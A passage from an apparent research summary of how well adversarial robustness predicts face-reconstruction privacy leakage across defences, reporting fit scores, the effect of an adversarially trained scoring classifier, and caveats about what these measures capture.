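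Smith and colleagues then tested whether robustness predicted leakage for the defences that had seemed to be exceptions. They fitted the relationship between robustness and leakage to the undefended model and the three original defences, then used it to predict the leakage of the other defences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the fit was 0.598 with the standard attack and 0.655 with the adapted one, so the exceptions followed the relationship only slightly more closely under the adapted attack.

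Changing how they scored the faces made more difference. The usual scoring classifier is trained in the ordinary way, and Smith and colleagues added an adversarially trained one. This alone raised the fit to 0.701, and combining it with the adapted attack raised it to 0.740. For one adversarially trained model, the share of correctly matched faces rose from 43.0% to 90.1% on the same images. Neither classifier is a true measure of what a person would recognise, and Smith and colleagues don't treat either as one. An adversarially trained classifier may be better at classifying images from adversarially trained models, which would strengthen the relationship without any change in what the models reveal. Human ratings of the same faces would help settle this.
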